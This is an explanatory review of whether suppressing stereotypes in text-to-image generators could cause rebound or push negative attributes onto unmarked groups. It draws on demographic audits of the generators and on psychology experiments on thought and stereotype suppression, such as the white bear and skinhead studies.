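# Stereotype suppression in image generators: does it cause rebound, and do negative attributes move to unmarked groups?

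## What would count as rebound in an image generator?

Text-to-image generators, which turn a written prompt into a picture, often reproduce stereotypes. They tend to show nurses as women and chief executives as men when the prompt doesn't mention gender. Developers try to suppress these links, and some of their corrections have visibly gone too far. Psychologists have described a similar effect in people, which they call rebound. In some experiments, participants who had tried to suppress a thought later had it more often than participants who had never tried. Whether an image generator can show rebound depends on what is measured and, above all, on which model the generator is compared with.

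### How a generator settles on a face

Most of the generators discussed here are diffusion models, which Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) describe in *Stable Bias*. During training, developers add random noise to an image step by step until the picture is no longer visible, and the model learns to undo one step at a time. A text encoder, often CLIP, converts each training image's caption into a list of numbers called an embedding, which guides the noise removal. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over a few dozen steps, guided by the embedding of the user's prompt. A number called the random seed fixes the starting noise. With the same settings, repeating a prompt and seed reproduces the picture, and changing only the seed usually produces a different person.

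The prompt "a photo of a CEO" doesn't specify gender, skin colour or age, so the model fills them in, and the result varies with the random seed. Over many seeds, the mix of people reflects associations the model learned in training, but it need not match the mix in the training images. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) generated 10,000 images of "a photo of a person" with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a widely used open model. They compared these with a sample of 88,714 images from LAION-5B, the web collection on which they say it was trained. Men and women were equally common in the sample, but 65% of the generated people were male. White people made up 63% of the sample but only 47% of the output. Researchers therefore have to measure a generator's mix by counting the people in its images, because they can't infer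 it from the training data.

The usual measure of a stereotype is a share of images. An auditor runs one prompt with many seeds, uses a classifier to label the apparent gender or race of each person, and reports the percentage with each label. The labels describe only appearance, since the people in the images do not exist.

### What the audits found

In *Stable Bias* (2023), an early audit, Luccioni and colleagues asked three systems for portraits of people in 146 professions and had a captioning model describe the results. Among captions that mentioned a gender, women accounted for 38% with Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% with Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, compared with 47% in US labour statistics. *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2023) reported that the software developers depicted by Stable Diffusion were white and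 male more often than real ones in the United States.

The skew persists in newer models. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, using five gender-neutral phrasings and the same 20 seeds throughout. An automatic classifier labelled 76.4% of the people male, and 57.6% even in occupations that mostly employ women. Women hold 48% of US science jobs by the broad category the study used, but made up between 1% and 18% of the generated scientists, depending on the model. One of the two researchers checked 50 labels by hand and agreed with 48. The check was small, but the error it found is far too low to explain gaps of this size.

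The male share also varied between generations. It was 77.0% and 77.3% in the first two models, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. A newer model can show more of a stereotype than an older one for reasons unrelated to suppression, so an earlier version is a poor comparison for detecting rebound.

Wording can change the figures even more. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) gave two commercial generators four prompts that most people would consider interchangeable, and made 400 images per prompt with each generator. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced 99.2% men for "a human being" and 27.5% men for "someone". A comparison between models therefore has to use exactly the same prompt.

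### Who goes without a label

Across all four prompts, GPT Image 1.5 produced 70.6% men, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced 93.7% women. Both produced mostly people whom the classifier labelled white, who made up more than 96% of the combined output. The term "unmarked group" describes this kind of default.

The idea of an unmarked group comes from linguistics. Nikolai Trubetzkoy used "mark" for a feature that one of two contrasting speech sounds has and the other lacks, and Roman Jakobson extended the notion to meaning. "Lion" is unmarked and can refer to the whole species, whereas "lioness" has an ending that marks it as female. Later writers applied the distinction to society, where people tend to leave the dominant category unnamed and name departures from it. In many Western settings, people say "a doctor" and "a woman doctor", or "a writer" and "a Black writer".

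Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, tested whether CLIP, a model that scores how well text fits an image, reproduces this habit. They took face photographs from FairFace, a dataset with race, gender and age labels, and scored each one against "a photo of a person" and against versions that named a race. They counted a face as unmarked if the plain label scored highest, which it did for just under half of white faces (47.9%) and for 5% or less of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Latino faces. The gap was smaller in the same test with gender labels, where the plain label scored highest for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women.

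Two other studies support the finding on race. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) repeated the comparison on three face datasets, and the plain label scored higher than "white person" for 51%, 54% and 33% of white faces. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) blended photographs of Black men into photographs of white men in 5% steps. The scores for "person" and "white" stayed almost equal and barely changed across the series, while the score for "Black" changed with the blend.

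CLIP guides many image generators, so its defaults may well pass into their pictures, but Luccioni and colleagues considered its effect on the images still unclear. Men are not the default in every model. For the prompt "person", *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) found 70% men in DALL-E 2 and 66% women in Stable Diffusion. A study of what happens to unmarked groups therefore has to establish which group is the default in the model it tests.

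### Four measurements

A claim about rebound needs the level of the stereotype, as a share of images, in four places:

- the original model;
- the debiased model, while the correction is in force;
- the debiased model after release, meaning after something ends or weakens the correction;
- a control, which is the original model given the same later treatment but never debiased.

If the level after release stays where debiasing put it, the correction has persisted. If it climbs back towards the control, or all the way to it, the model has relapsed. Only a level above the control is rebound. (A debiased model that shows more of the stereotype than the original while the correction is still in force would be a case of immediate enhancement, which psychologists also look for in people.)

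Suppose that 80% of a model's chief executives are men and that debiasing lowers this to 50%. The numbers below are invented.

| Original | Debiased | Debiased, after release | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 80% | Persistence |
| 80% | 50% | 70% | 80% | Relapse, two-thirds of the way back |
| 80% | 50% | 90% | 80% | Rebound of 10 points |
| 80% | 50% | 70% | 60% | Rebound of 10 points, although below the original |
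| 80% | 50% | 90% | 95% | Relapse, although above the original |

The last two rows show why the original model cannot stand in for the control, because later training alone can shift a stereotype in either direction. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, built all four versions of several generators: original, edited, fine-tuned only, and edited then fine-tuned. Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller set of data, which here included pictures in the style of a Japanese comic. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, one fine-tuning method moved the gender ratio for "hairdresser" from 0.83 to 0.62, where 0.5 is parity, in a model that nobody had debiased. With about 30 images per profession, a shift of that size could still be chance. But a study without the fine-tuned-only model could not distinguish such a shift from an effect of the earlier correction.

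Chance can affect any of these comparisons. Gupta and Brown give a margin of error of up to 9.8 points for a share based on 100 images. In the third row of the table, with 100 images per model, the difference between 80% and 90% would have a margin of almost ten points, about as large as the rebound itself. A thousand images per model would reduce it to roughly three. Reusing the same seeds in every model also helps, because the tester can then see which pictures changed.

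Many of the best-known stereotypes are also unsuitable for testing rebound, because the stereotyped group already appears in all or nearly all of the images. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found that every CEO was male in two Stable Diffusion models, and 98% were in Emu, a generator from Meta. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports nearly 100% women for "nurse" and about 98% men for "farmer" in Stable Diffusion 1.4. A share cannot exceed 100%, so a model that starts there can relapse completely but cannot show a rebound, whatever has happened inside it. A fair test needs stereotypes of moderate strength or a finer measure than a share.

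Outsiders have no uncorrected copy of a commercial system to test, so only one of the four numbers is available. In the same CEO comparison, OpenAI's generator produced only 22% men, and an outsider cannot tell how much of that figure comes from the model and how much from a correction.

### Overcorrection and displacement

Identifying overcorrection requires only a target, not a release or a control. If the aim is 50% men and the debiased model produces 20%, it has overcorrected. But researchers choose different targets. AlDahoul and colleagues aimed for equal shares of six racial groups and two genders. Gupta and Brown compared their images with US labour statistics, in which 31% of chief executives are women. A generator that makes half its chief executives women meets a target of equal shares but overshoots one based on the workforce by 19 percentage points. Anyone who alleges overcorrection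 should therefore name the target. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) applies the word to Grok-2 Image, which produced few or no white people for several occupations under the study's controlled prompts, missing both a target of equal shares and one based on a mixed workforce.

Displacement occurs when suppressing a negative attribute for one group raises it for another, above that other group's level in the control. Some displacement follows from arithmetic. Most of the people SDXL produced for "criminal" were Black, according to AlDahoul and colleagues. If a correction lowers that share, the combined share of other groups must rise, because the shares add up to 100%. This rise fits the definition, but any successful correction would produce it.

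A more telling test is to name the group in the prompt, for instance "a photo of a white man", and count how often the picture contains a weapon or a run-down house. These rates do not have to add up to a fixed total across groups, so if the rate for white men were higher in the debiased model than in the control, arithmetic could not explain it.

### What "release" means for a model

A tester has to decide what ends the suppression in an image generator, because a model has no equivalent of the moment when a person stops trying to suppress a thought. That choice affects which outcomes are possible.

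The closest equivalent is later fine-tuning, as in the experiments of He and colleagues. A developer debiases a model, and someone else then trains it further for an unrelated purpose, such as a drawing style. The new training changes the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) that hold the correction, or at least weights that interact with them. Any of the outcomes in the table could follow.

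Removing a prompt rewriter is a much simpler case. Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, used a language model to reword prompts before they reached three commercial generators. Their index of stereotypical content fell by 69% for occupations, 61% for nationalities and 51% for adjectives such as "smart" or "rude". The generators did not change, so removing the rewriter leaves the original model, which is also the control. Apart from sampling noise, stereotyping must therefore return to its original level (full relapse) and cannot exceed it (rebound). This reasoning holds only if the developer changed nothing else, which users of a hosted service cannot check. Luccioni and colleagues could not confirm that they were querying the same version of DALL-E 2 from one day to the next.

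Release can also mean using prompts that the correction did not cover. This is a looser sense of the word, since the correction still applies to other prompts. The proper control is the original model on the same uncovered prompts. How far a correction extends depends on its design. AlDahoul and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on 21 professions and tested it on other professions and on traits such as "intelligent" and "criminal", and the near-equal split of men and women carried over. Their system picks at random among twelve sets of weights, one for each combination of race and gender, so it does not need to recognise the profession.

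A correction tied to particular phrases may work less well on other prompts. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested four generators on prompts for people in 92 occupations, first with no setting, then in a fitting one and then in an unrelated one. Three of the four generators produced only female dancers, whatever the setting. The study did not debias any of these models, so the result cannot show how a correction works outside the prompts it targets. But it gives testers a reason to check other prompts, because a model that passes on "a photo of a dancer" may still produce only women when the dancer is doing something else.

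## How strong is the evidence that suppressed thoughts rebound in people?

The idea that suppression might strengthen an image generator's stereotypes comes from research on people, which grew after an experiment that asked participants not to think about a white bear. Psychologists have repeated and varied that experiment many times, and they disagree about whether the effect it found is real.

### The white bear experiment

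Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987), in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, asked 34 students to sit alone with a tape recorder and say whatever came to mind. After some practice, half of the students spent five minutes trying not to think of a white bear and then five minutes trying to think of one. The other half did the tasks in the opposite order. Everyone rang a bell whenever they thought of the bear, and the researchers counted the rings and the spoken mentions.

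Students who were trying not to think of the bear still reported the thought more than once a minute. When asked to think of it for five minutes, students who had already suppressed the thought reported it about 22 times, compared with about 16 times among students who had not yet suppressed anything. The students who had suppressed it first also rang the bell more frequently as the five minutes went on, whereas the ringing slowed down in every other period of the experiment.

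This meets the definition of rebound, because the comparison group had done no suppressing before it was measured. But the students had been told to think of the bear, so the extra thoughts were not unwanted. One group also did this task in the first five minutes and the other in the second five, so practice or tiredness could have affected the counts.

A second experiment, with 49 students, added a group that had to try to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind during suppression. In the later period, these students reported the bear 21 times on average, compared with about 34 times for students who had suppressed it without a distractor and about 15 times for students who had not yet suppressed it. This method, which the researchers called focused distraction, therefore seemed to prevent most of the rebound. It did not make suppression itself easier, since the Volkswagen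 group thought of the bear about as often as the others while trying to avoid it.

The students who suppressed without a distractor had also reported the most bear thoughts during suppression, so they may have been more inclined to report such thoughts. Time spent talking about the bear is a useful check because it did not differ between the groups during suppression. In the later period, students who had suppressed without a distractor talked about the bear for about 116 seconds on average, compared with about 65 seconds in each of the other groups, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

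### Why a suppressed thought might return

Wegner and colleagues chose the Volkswagen to test an explanation based on reminders. Someone trying not to think of a bear looks for something else to think about, such as the light switch. The light switch soon gets dull, and the person remembers the task and thinks of the bear again. The person then tries another object, and after five minutes much of the room is linked to the bear. Once the ban ends, these objects act as reminders. A single distractor should create fewer links and so less rebound, and students given one did show less. By the same reasoning, students who mentioned the Volkswagen more often should later have thought of the bear less, but they did not.

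In 1994 Wegner proposed a broader explanation, ironic process theory, which divides suppression into two processes. It works as follows:

1. A person decides to avoid a thought and starts searching for other things to think about. The search takes effort and attention.
2. A second process automatically checks whether the unwanted thought has appeared. It needs very little attention.
3. While the person can concentrate, the search succeeds and the thought mostly stays away.
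4. If another task takes up the person's attention, the search falters but the checking continues. Checking for a thought keeps it easy to bring to mind, so the thought breaks through.
5. When the person stops trying, the search ends while the thought is still unusually easy to bring to mind, and it comes back more often than if the person had never suppressed it.

Step 4 describes immediate enhancement and step 5 describes rebound, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Psychologists test step 4 by adding cognitive load, such as by having people memorise a nine-digit number while they suppress a thought. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) attributes immediate enhancement to a failed search but explains rebound mainly through reminders. On this account, rebound should occur with or without load.

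A third explanation is reactance, the urge to do something because someone has forbidden it. Wegner and colleagues rejected this explanation in 1987. They argued that an order to think of a bear also restricts a person's freedom, so it should have produced an equally strong urge to avoid the bear, but it did not.

Wallaert, Ward and Mann (2023), in *Taming the white bear*, replied that being told not to do something feels more restrictive than being told to do something. In their pilot study of 181 students given candy, those told to leave it alone felt less free to eat it than those given no instruction, while those told to eat it felt no less free to eat other things.

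Their main experiment tested whether weakening the ban would help. They asked 108 students to write down their thoughts for five minutes and tick a column whenever they thought of a white bear. Half were told to try not to think of one. The others were told the same, with "but of course if you need to, feel free" added. Each student also memorised a number.

| Number to memorise | Plain ban | Ban with permission |
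|---|---|---|
| One digit | 3.2 bear thoughts | 2.8 bear thoughts |
| Nine digits | 6.0 bear thoughts | 3.2 bear thoughts |

The heavier memory load, a nine-digit number, hurt suppression only when people were told to avoid the thought without being given permission to fail. Ironic process theory does not easily explain this, because permission to fail should not make the number easier to remember. However, in a follow-up with 339 students, those given permission said they tried somewhat less hard. The experiment supports reactance as a cause of failed suppression, but it did not test rebound, because it measured thoughts only during suppression and had no group that wasn't suppressing.

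Jens Förster and Nira Liberman proposed a fourth explanation. People who keep thinking of the bear despite trying not to may infer that they must want to think about it, and so do it more freely once the ban ends. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, notes that this account fits some results that are hard to explain with ironic process theory. She also doubts that any single theory explains all the white bear data, because the results are so inconsistent.

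### How large the effects are

Wang and colleagues pooled the results of 31 studies from 1987 to 2015 in a meta-analysis. They expressed each result as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread among individuals). A positive d here means people who suppressed a thought had it more, or had it closer to mind, than the control group.

| When the thought was measured | Results pooled | Participants | d (95% confidence interval) |
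|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression, no load | 35 | 1,537 | −1.38 (−1.84 to −0.93) |
| During suppression, with load | 7 | 355 | 0.34 (0.07 to 0.61) |
| After suppression, no load | 38 | 1,555 | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.36) |
| After suppression that took place under load | 3 | 81 | 0.08 (−0.75 to 0.90) |
| After suppression, all studies | 41 | 1,636 | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.35) |

A d of 0.19 is small. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, there is about a 55% chance that a randomly chosen suppressor would have the thought more often than a randomly chosen control participant, compared with 50% if suppression had no effect.

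Wang and colleagues included only studies whose control participants had to concentrate on the thought, and left out comparisons with people who could think about anything. The figure of −1.38 therefore shows that people who try to avoid a thought have it much less than people who try to have it. It doesn't measure how telling people to suppress a thought compares with letting them think about anything.

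The same choice complicates the evidence for immediate enhancement. The figure of 0.34 means that people who were avoiding a thought had more of it than people who were concentrating on it, but load disrupts concentration as well as suppression. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which distracted people who were trying to concentrate on a thought had less of it. This widens the gap even if suppression does nothing unusual.

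How the studies measured thoughts may matter as much as load. Five of the seven results under load came from indirect measures, such as reaction times, and all five were positive. The other two came from people's own reports and were negative. The only indirect measurement taken during suppression without load, in a study of 29 people, was also positive (0.99). Wang and colleagues suspect that people underreport forbidden thoughts to appear to be following instructions. If so, the indirect measures would be more trustworthy, but the difference between −1.38 and 0.34 would partly reflect how thoughts were measured.

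The usual control for rebound has a different weakness. In most of the studies with separate groups, control participants concentrated on the thought in both periods, and the researchers compared the groups in the second. By then, the control participants could have run out of things to think about. In the first white bear experiment, students who had not suppressed anything rang the bell less often as the five minutes went on. If the control group was bored, the suppressors would seem to have rebounded even if suppression had no effect. A cleaner comparison would give the control group an unrelated task first and then the same test.

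### Why the average may overstate rebound

Small studies can bias a meta-analysis. With few participants, only a large difference reaches statistical significance, and journals are more likely to publish significant results. If small studies without significant results go unpublished, the average effect across the published ones will be too high.

The meta-analysis's four largest samples that measured rebound had 87 to 144 people each. In all four, people had the thought slightly less after suppression (d between −0.12 and −0.19). Three of the four compared people with their own earlier baseline rather than a separate control group, so they are not ideal tests. But if rebound were a dependable effect, at least some of these samples should have shown it.

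Wang and colleagues tried to correct for the problem with a method that relates the size of each result to its precision and estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. The corrected estimate of rebound was −0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Immediate enhancement under load remained significant after the same correction, although it rests on only seven results. The original average of 0.19 also depends on the assumption that the true effect varies from study to study, which gives small studies relatively more influence. Under the assumption of a single true effect, the 38 results without load average 0.03.

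The correction is not conclusive. Wang and colleagues point out that it works poorly when results vary a lot between studies, as these do, and that it cannot prove that anyone withheld unfavourable results. They consider it unwise to decide from this evidence whether rebound exists, and they call for large experiments across several laboratories, preregistered so that the methods and analysis are fixed in advance.

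Earlier meta-analyses do not resolve the doubt. Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001) and Magee, Harden and Teachman (2012) both found rebound after suppression but no immediate enhancement during it. Neither reported separate results for immediate enhancement with and without cognitive load, so Wang and colleagues conducted a new meta-analysis. The three analyses use overlapping sets of experiments, so their agreement about rebound is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

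Niczyporuk calculates that the effect ran in the opposite direction in 18% of the cases that Abramowitz and colleagues analysed, and in 46% of those in the 2020 analysis. She takes this as a possible sign that rebound is a product of publication bias. The percentages alone are weaker evidence than they seem, because if the true effect were 0.19, more than a quarter of experiments with 40 participants would show the opposite effect by chance. The results of the largest samples are a better reason to doubt rebound.

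### Experiments in which suppression leads to forgetting

A separate line of research suggests the opposite. In the think/no-think task, which Anderson and Green introduced in 2001, people learn several dozen pairs of items, usually words. They then see the first word of a pair for a few seconds at a time. For some pairs they recall the second word, and for others they try to keep it out of mind. A third set of pairs does not appear in this phase. At the end, the researchers give a surprise memory test on every pair.

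People usually remember the suppressed words less well than the words from the third set. Those pairs are a good control because the same person learned them at the same time and did nothing with them afterwards. The forgetting also appears, though less reliably, when the test uses a new cue, such as "insect" and the letter "r" for "roach". This suggests that suppression weakens the memory itself as well as its link to the original cue. Anderson and Green found that paying people for every correct answer did not remove the effect, so participants are unlikely to be holding back words they remember.

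According to Niczyporuk, two meta-analyses of this task found a small to moderate effect in healthy people, with less evidence of publication bias than in the white bear studies. One found no significant effect in people with psychiatric disorders or milder symptoms. Some experiments with healthy people also failed to find the effect, and a multi-site replication was still under way when she wrote.

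The two tasks differ in ways that could explain the conflict. In the white bear task, people have to remember what they are avoiding to follow the instruction, and they must keep avoiding it for minutes. In the think/no-think task, they see only a cue and have to stop one memory for a few seconds. The outcomes also differ, since white bear studies usually measure how often a thought occurs, whereas think/no-think studies test whether someone can retrieve a memory. A person could find a memory harder to recall on request and still be troubled by it at other times.

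*Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (Mamat and Anderson, 2023) used a version of the think/no-think task with more personal material. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 120 adults from 16 countries listed events they feared, hoped for or considered routine, each with a cue word. Over three days of online training, 61 of them practised suppressing some of their fears, and the other 59 practised suppressing neutral events. Each person suppressed each of these events 36 times. Events of the same kind that they did not practise suppressing served as the control.

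Immediately after training, people recalled fewer details of the suppressed events than of the control events, and the suppressed events had lost more vividness. Six of the 61 people who had suppressed fears rated those fears as more vivid than before training. But five people reported the same change for control fears, so suppression is unlikely to have caused it. People with more intense fears were no more likely to get worse, and on average their suppressed fears lost more vividness.

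Three months later, there was still no sign of rebound. Fourteen of the 61 people rated their suppressed fears as more vivid than before training, while 21 did so for the control fears. However, the extra forgetting had disappeared, and people remembered suppressed and control events equally well. In an image generator, this would count as a full relapse. Mamat and Anderson stress that the suppressed events were still less vivid and harder to recall than before training. But the control events had faded to a similar degree, so time alone could explain this.

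The three-month result is also limited as a test of what happens when suppression ends, because most participants chose to keep using the technique. 82% reported using it during those months on the fears or other events from their training. A delayed rebound might not appear in people who are still suppressing.

### What follows for the premise

Niczyporuk concludes that the paradoxical effects of suppression "have not been convincingly demonstrated", and that healthy people can suppress thoughts successfully, at least in the short term. She gives the think/no-think research more weight because its findings replicate better. Those findings are good evidence that suppression can cause forgetting, but weaker evidence against rebound, because the think/no-think and white bear tasks measure different things. The white bear studies themselves provide stronger evidence against rebound, since their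 average effect is small and disappears after correction. Wang and colleagues offer the main counterargument, that the correction may be wrong, which leaves rebound possible but adds no new evidence for it.

Rebound in people is disputed, so it should not be treated as an established fact that image generators either share or lack. Even if the average of 0.19 is correct, the difference is small and comes mostly from tests lasting about five minutes. Wang and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the effect lasts beyond the first ten minutes after suppression, so the human evidence offers little basis for predicting that a debiased model will become more stereotyped months later.

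An image generator that shows no rebound would not necessarily differ from people, who may not show it either. If a generator did show rebound, we could not use the human research to explain why, because psychologists have not settled on a cause. The experiments most relevant to image generators asked people to suppress a stereotype. These have to be judged on their own results, because the white bear studies provide little support for them.

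## Does suppressing a stereotype make people stereotype more, and about other groups?

Stereotype suppression is harder to study than suppressing thoughts of a white bear, because people differ in whether they hold a stereotype and in how much they mind using it. The best-known evidence that suppressing a stereotype makes it stronger comes from *Out of mind but back in sight* (Macrae, Bodenhausen and colleagues, 1994), which reports three experiments on stereotypes of skinheads. Experiments with other groups have given mixed results. A few also tested whether suppression changes how people judge someone outside the stereotyped group.

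### The skinhead experiments

In all three experiments, participants in Britain first saw a photograph of a skinhead and spent five minutes describing a typical day in that person's life. One group was told to avoid stereotypes, and the control group was not. Raters found the first group's descriptions less stereotypical than the control group's.

The second task differed in each experiment. In the first experiment, everyone described another skinhead, this time with no instruction about stereotypes, and raters scored the descriptions from 1 to 9. In the second experiment, participants expected to meet the skinhead from the photograph and chose a seat in a row of eight, with the skinhead's belongings on the first seat. In the third, they decided whether strings of letters were words, and some of the words fitted the skinhead stereotype.

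| Test | After suppression | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypicality of the second description (1 to 9) | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| Seat chosen (belongings on seat 1) | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Time to recognise stereotypic words | 571 ms | 690 ms |

Kennedy (2009) gives these averages in *Suppressing Stereotypes of the Poor*, a doctoral thesis on the same effect. All three differences point towards rebound, and the comparison is fair because the control group did everything the suppressors did except suppress. Kennedy's summary of the experiments leaves out the sample sizes and the spread of scores, so we can't tell from it how precise the averages are.

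As in the white bear studies, the control participants may have used up their most obvious ideas before the second description, because they had already described one skinhead freely. The word test is less open to this objection. Wyer, Sherman and Stroessner (2000), in *The Roles of Motivation and Ability in Controlling the Consequences of Stereotype*, note that the stereotype also came to mind more easily for the control participants in that experiment than for people who had not encountered a skinhead at all. Describing a skinhead had therefore not exhausted the stereotype, and it came to mind even more easily for participants who had suppressed it.

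Seating distance is harder to interpret. In *The space between us* (2008), white participants sat further from a Black conversation partner when they were at risk of appearing racist, and neither their open nor their unconscious prejudice predicted the distance. Few people worry about seeming prejudiced against skinheads, but a warning about stereotypes could still make someone nervous about meeting one, so the extra distance might reflect unease rather than a stronger stereotype.

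In *Suppression as a Stereotype Control Strategy*, Monteith, Sherman and Devine (1998) object that the writing task may make people rehearse the stereotype. Unlike someone avoiding thoughts of a white bear, who can think about anything else, someone describing a skinhead has to keep thinking about skinheads. They may deliberately recall the stereotype repeatedly to check that they haven't written any of it, which would make it easier to recall later. The stereotype would still be stronger than in the control group, but the experiments would provide little evidence about the automatic checking that ironic process theory describes.

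Rebound does not seem to require an instruction to suppress the stereotype. Monteith and colleagues describe a study in which Macrae, Bodenhausen and Milne made some participants self-conscious, which led them to describe a male hairdresser less stereotypically without being told to. Some of them described a second hairdresser after the self-consciousness had faded, and these descriptions were more stereotypical than those of a control group that was never made self-conscious. Participants who stayed self-conscious kept avoiding the stereotype.

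In another experiment by the same researchers, participants listened to an account of an older person that contained 12 stereotypical details and 18 others. A week later, those who had suppressed stereotypes while listening remembered more of the stereotypical details, and fewer of the others, than the control group. This is a lasting drawback of suppression, but it isn't clearly rebound, because suppressing stereotypes while listening may have changed what participants learned.

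### Sexist sentences under time pressure

In an earlier study by Wegner, Erber and Bowman, often cited alongside the skinhead experiments, participants completed sentences such as "Women who go out with a lot of men are ...", which could end with "popular" or with a sexist insult. Half were told to avoid being sexist. Half had to answer immediately, while the others had ten seconds.

With ten seconds to answer, people who were trying not to be sexist gave fewer sexist completions than people with no instruction. When they had to answer immediately, they gave more.

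Monteith and colleagues argue that this is not rebound. People who suppressed under time pressure gave about as many sexist completions as the group they treat as the control, who had ten seconds and no instruction. They think time pressure only stopped suppression from working.

Their choice of control is questionable because the two groups differed in time pressure as well as instructions. The group that had to answer immediately but had no instruction is a closer match, and the hurried suppressors were more sexist than that group, which is immediate enhancement. Neither comparison can show rebound, because the researchers measured sexism only while people were still trying to suppress it.

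The two comparisons also imply that, among people given no instruction, those who were hurried gave fewer sexist answers than those who weren't. Ironic process theory doesn't predict this difference, which accounts for part of the gap between the two hurried groups.

### When rebound does not appear

People generally think it acceptable to stereotype skinheads. Monteith and colleagues argue that this makes rebound unusually easy to find with skinheads, since people have no reason to hold back once they are no longer told to suppress the stereotype. They expected weaker or less consistent rebound for groups that people feel they ought to treat fairly.

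Monteith, Spicer and Tooman tested this using photographs of gay couples and participants low or high in prejudice against gay people. In one experiment, participants described a couple's day and then took a memory test in which some of the words related to stereotypes of gay men. Among highly prejudiced participants, those who had suppressed the stereotype recalled more of these words than those who had not, and more than a group that had written about a vacation. Participants low in prejudice showed no such difference.

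Their other experiment closely followed the first skinhead study, and participants wrote their second description about a different gay couple. This time there was no rebound at either level of prejudice. Highly prejudiced participants who had suppressed the stereotype wrote slightly less stereotypical second descriptions than the control group, but the difference was not significant.

Monteith and colleagues reconcile the two results by distinguishing between activating a stereotype and applying it. On their account, suppression made the stereotype easier to bring to mind, but the first instruction had also reminded people that prejudice was unacceptable, so they kept the stereotype out of the second description. The explanation is reasonable, but it combines results from separate experiments, and nobody measured activation and application in the same people.

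When people are motivated to avoid a stereotype, suppressing it may lead them to overcorrect rather than rebound. Pressly and Devine selected participants who objected to stereotyping Black people but not to stereotyping skinheads. After suppressing the skinhead stereotype, participants judged a later skinhead more stereotypically than a person whose group they didn't know. But after suppressing the stereotype of Black people, they judged a Black man less stereotypically than a control group, which had suppressed nothing, judged a man of unstated race.

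Suppressing a stereotype takes effort, so it should fail when people are busy. Wyer and colleagues tested this with 162 students, who described a day in the life of a Black or Asian American man and later judged another man of the same race. Some had to remember an eight-digit number while reading about the second man. Among these students, those who had suppressed the stereotype earlier judged him more stereotypically. Earlier suppression made no difference for students who didn't have to remember a number. The researchers had predicted this pattern, and the difference between the two conditions was statistically significant.

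Hall and Crisp (2003), in *Anxiety-Induced Response Perseverance and Stereotyping Change*, expected anxiety to have a similar effect, because it also takes up attention. They asked 54 students to describe a Chinese person's day and then to judge a Chinese woman. Before the second task, they told some students they would have to give a five-minute talk on camera. Among students who did not expect a talk, stereotyping rose by 3.5 points after suppression and 2.0 points without it, which was not a significant difference. Among anxious students, it rose by 0.9 points after suppression and 2.9 points without it. But the judges found no difference between the first descriptions of suppressors and controls, so it's doubtful that the suppressors had suppressed the stereotype.

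Practice may also matter, because people who have tried for years to avoid prejudice could have become good at it. Monteith and colleagues cite a study by Kelly and Kahn in support, in which participants could suppress their own recurring unwanted thoughts without rebound, but not thoughts of a white bear. This evidence is indirect because the thoughts were not stereotypes.

Practised suppressors may also have a replacement thought ready, like the red Volkswagen in the white bear experiment. For stereotypes, the obvious replacement is a counter-stereotype. Blair and Banaji told some participants to expect a woman's name after a stereotypically male word and a man's name after a stereotypically female one. This weakened the usual automatic association, even when the name followed the word by a third of a second or less. People can also imagine life from the other person's position. Galinsky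 and Moskowitz (2000), in *Perspective-Taking*, compared this with suppression and found that taking the other person's perspective reduced stereotyping on both a conscious and a nonconscious task.

Prejudice, motivation, attention and practice could all plausibly influence rebound, but together they can explain almost any result after the fact, including a failure to find it. Monteith and colleagues called their evidence preliminary. The experiment with the eight-digit number is more persuasive than most because the researchers specified in advance when rebound would and would not appear.

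### Has anyone repeated the skinhead experiments?

No direct or preregistered replication of the 1994 experiments appears to have been published. That is a serious gap, given the doubts about rebound in the white bear studies. Several studies have used similar methods with other groups, and their results are not encouraging. Kennedy lists one by Hodson and Dovidio in which participants who suppressed stereotypes of Black people showed no rebound.

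The largest recent test is in *The role of perspective-taking in suppressing stereotypes about mathematics* (Yamamoto and Oka, 2023). They showed 328 Japanese university students a photograph of a woman and asked them to imagine her in a mathematics class. Some had to suppress stereotypes about mathematical ability, and some had to imagine themselves in her place. Everyone then rated a second woman's ability and guessed her score on a test out of 100.

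Earlier suppression had no significant effect on either measure. Among students who had not tried to take the first woman's perspective, the average guess works out at about 62 after suppression and 64 without it. Yamamoto and Oka report that women in this group guessed lower after suppression (57 against 66), while men guessed slightly higher (66 against 62). This gender difference comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be confirmed in a new study. The students also knew that the first task was about prejudice and may have continued to suppress during the second, which would hide any rebound.

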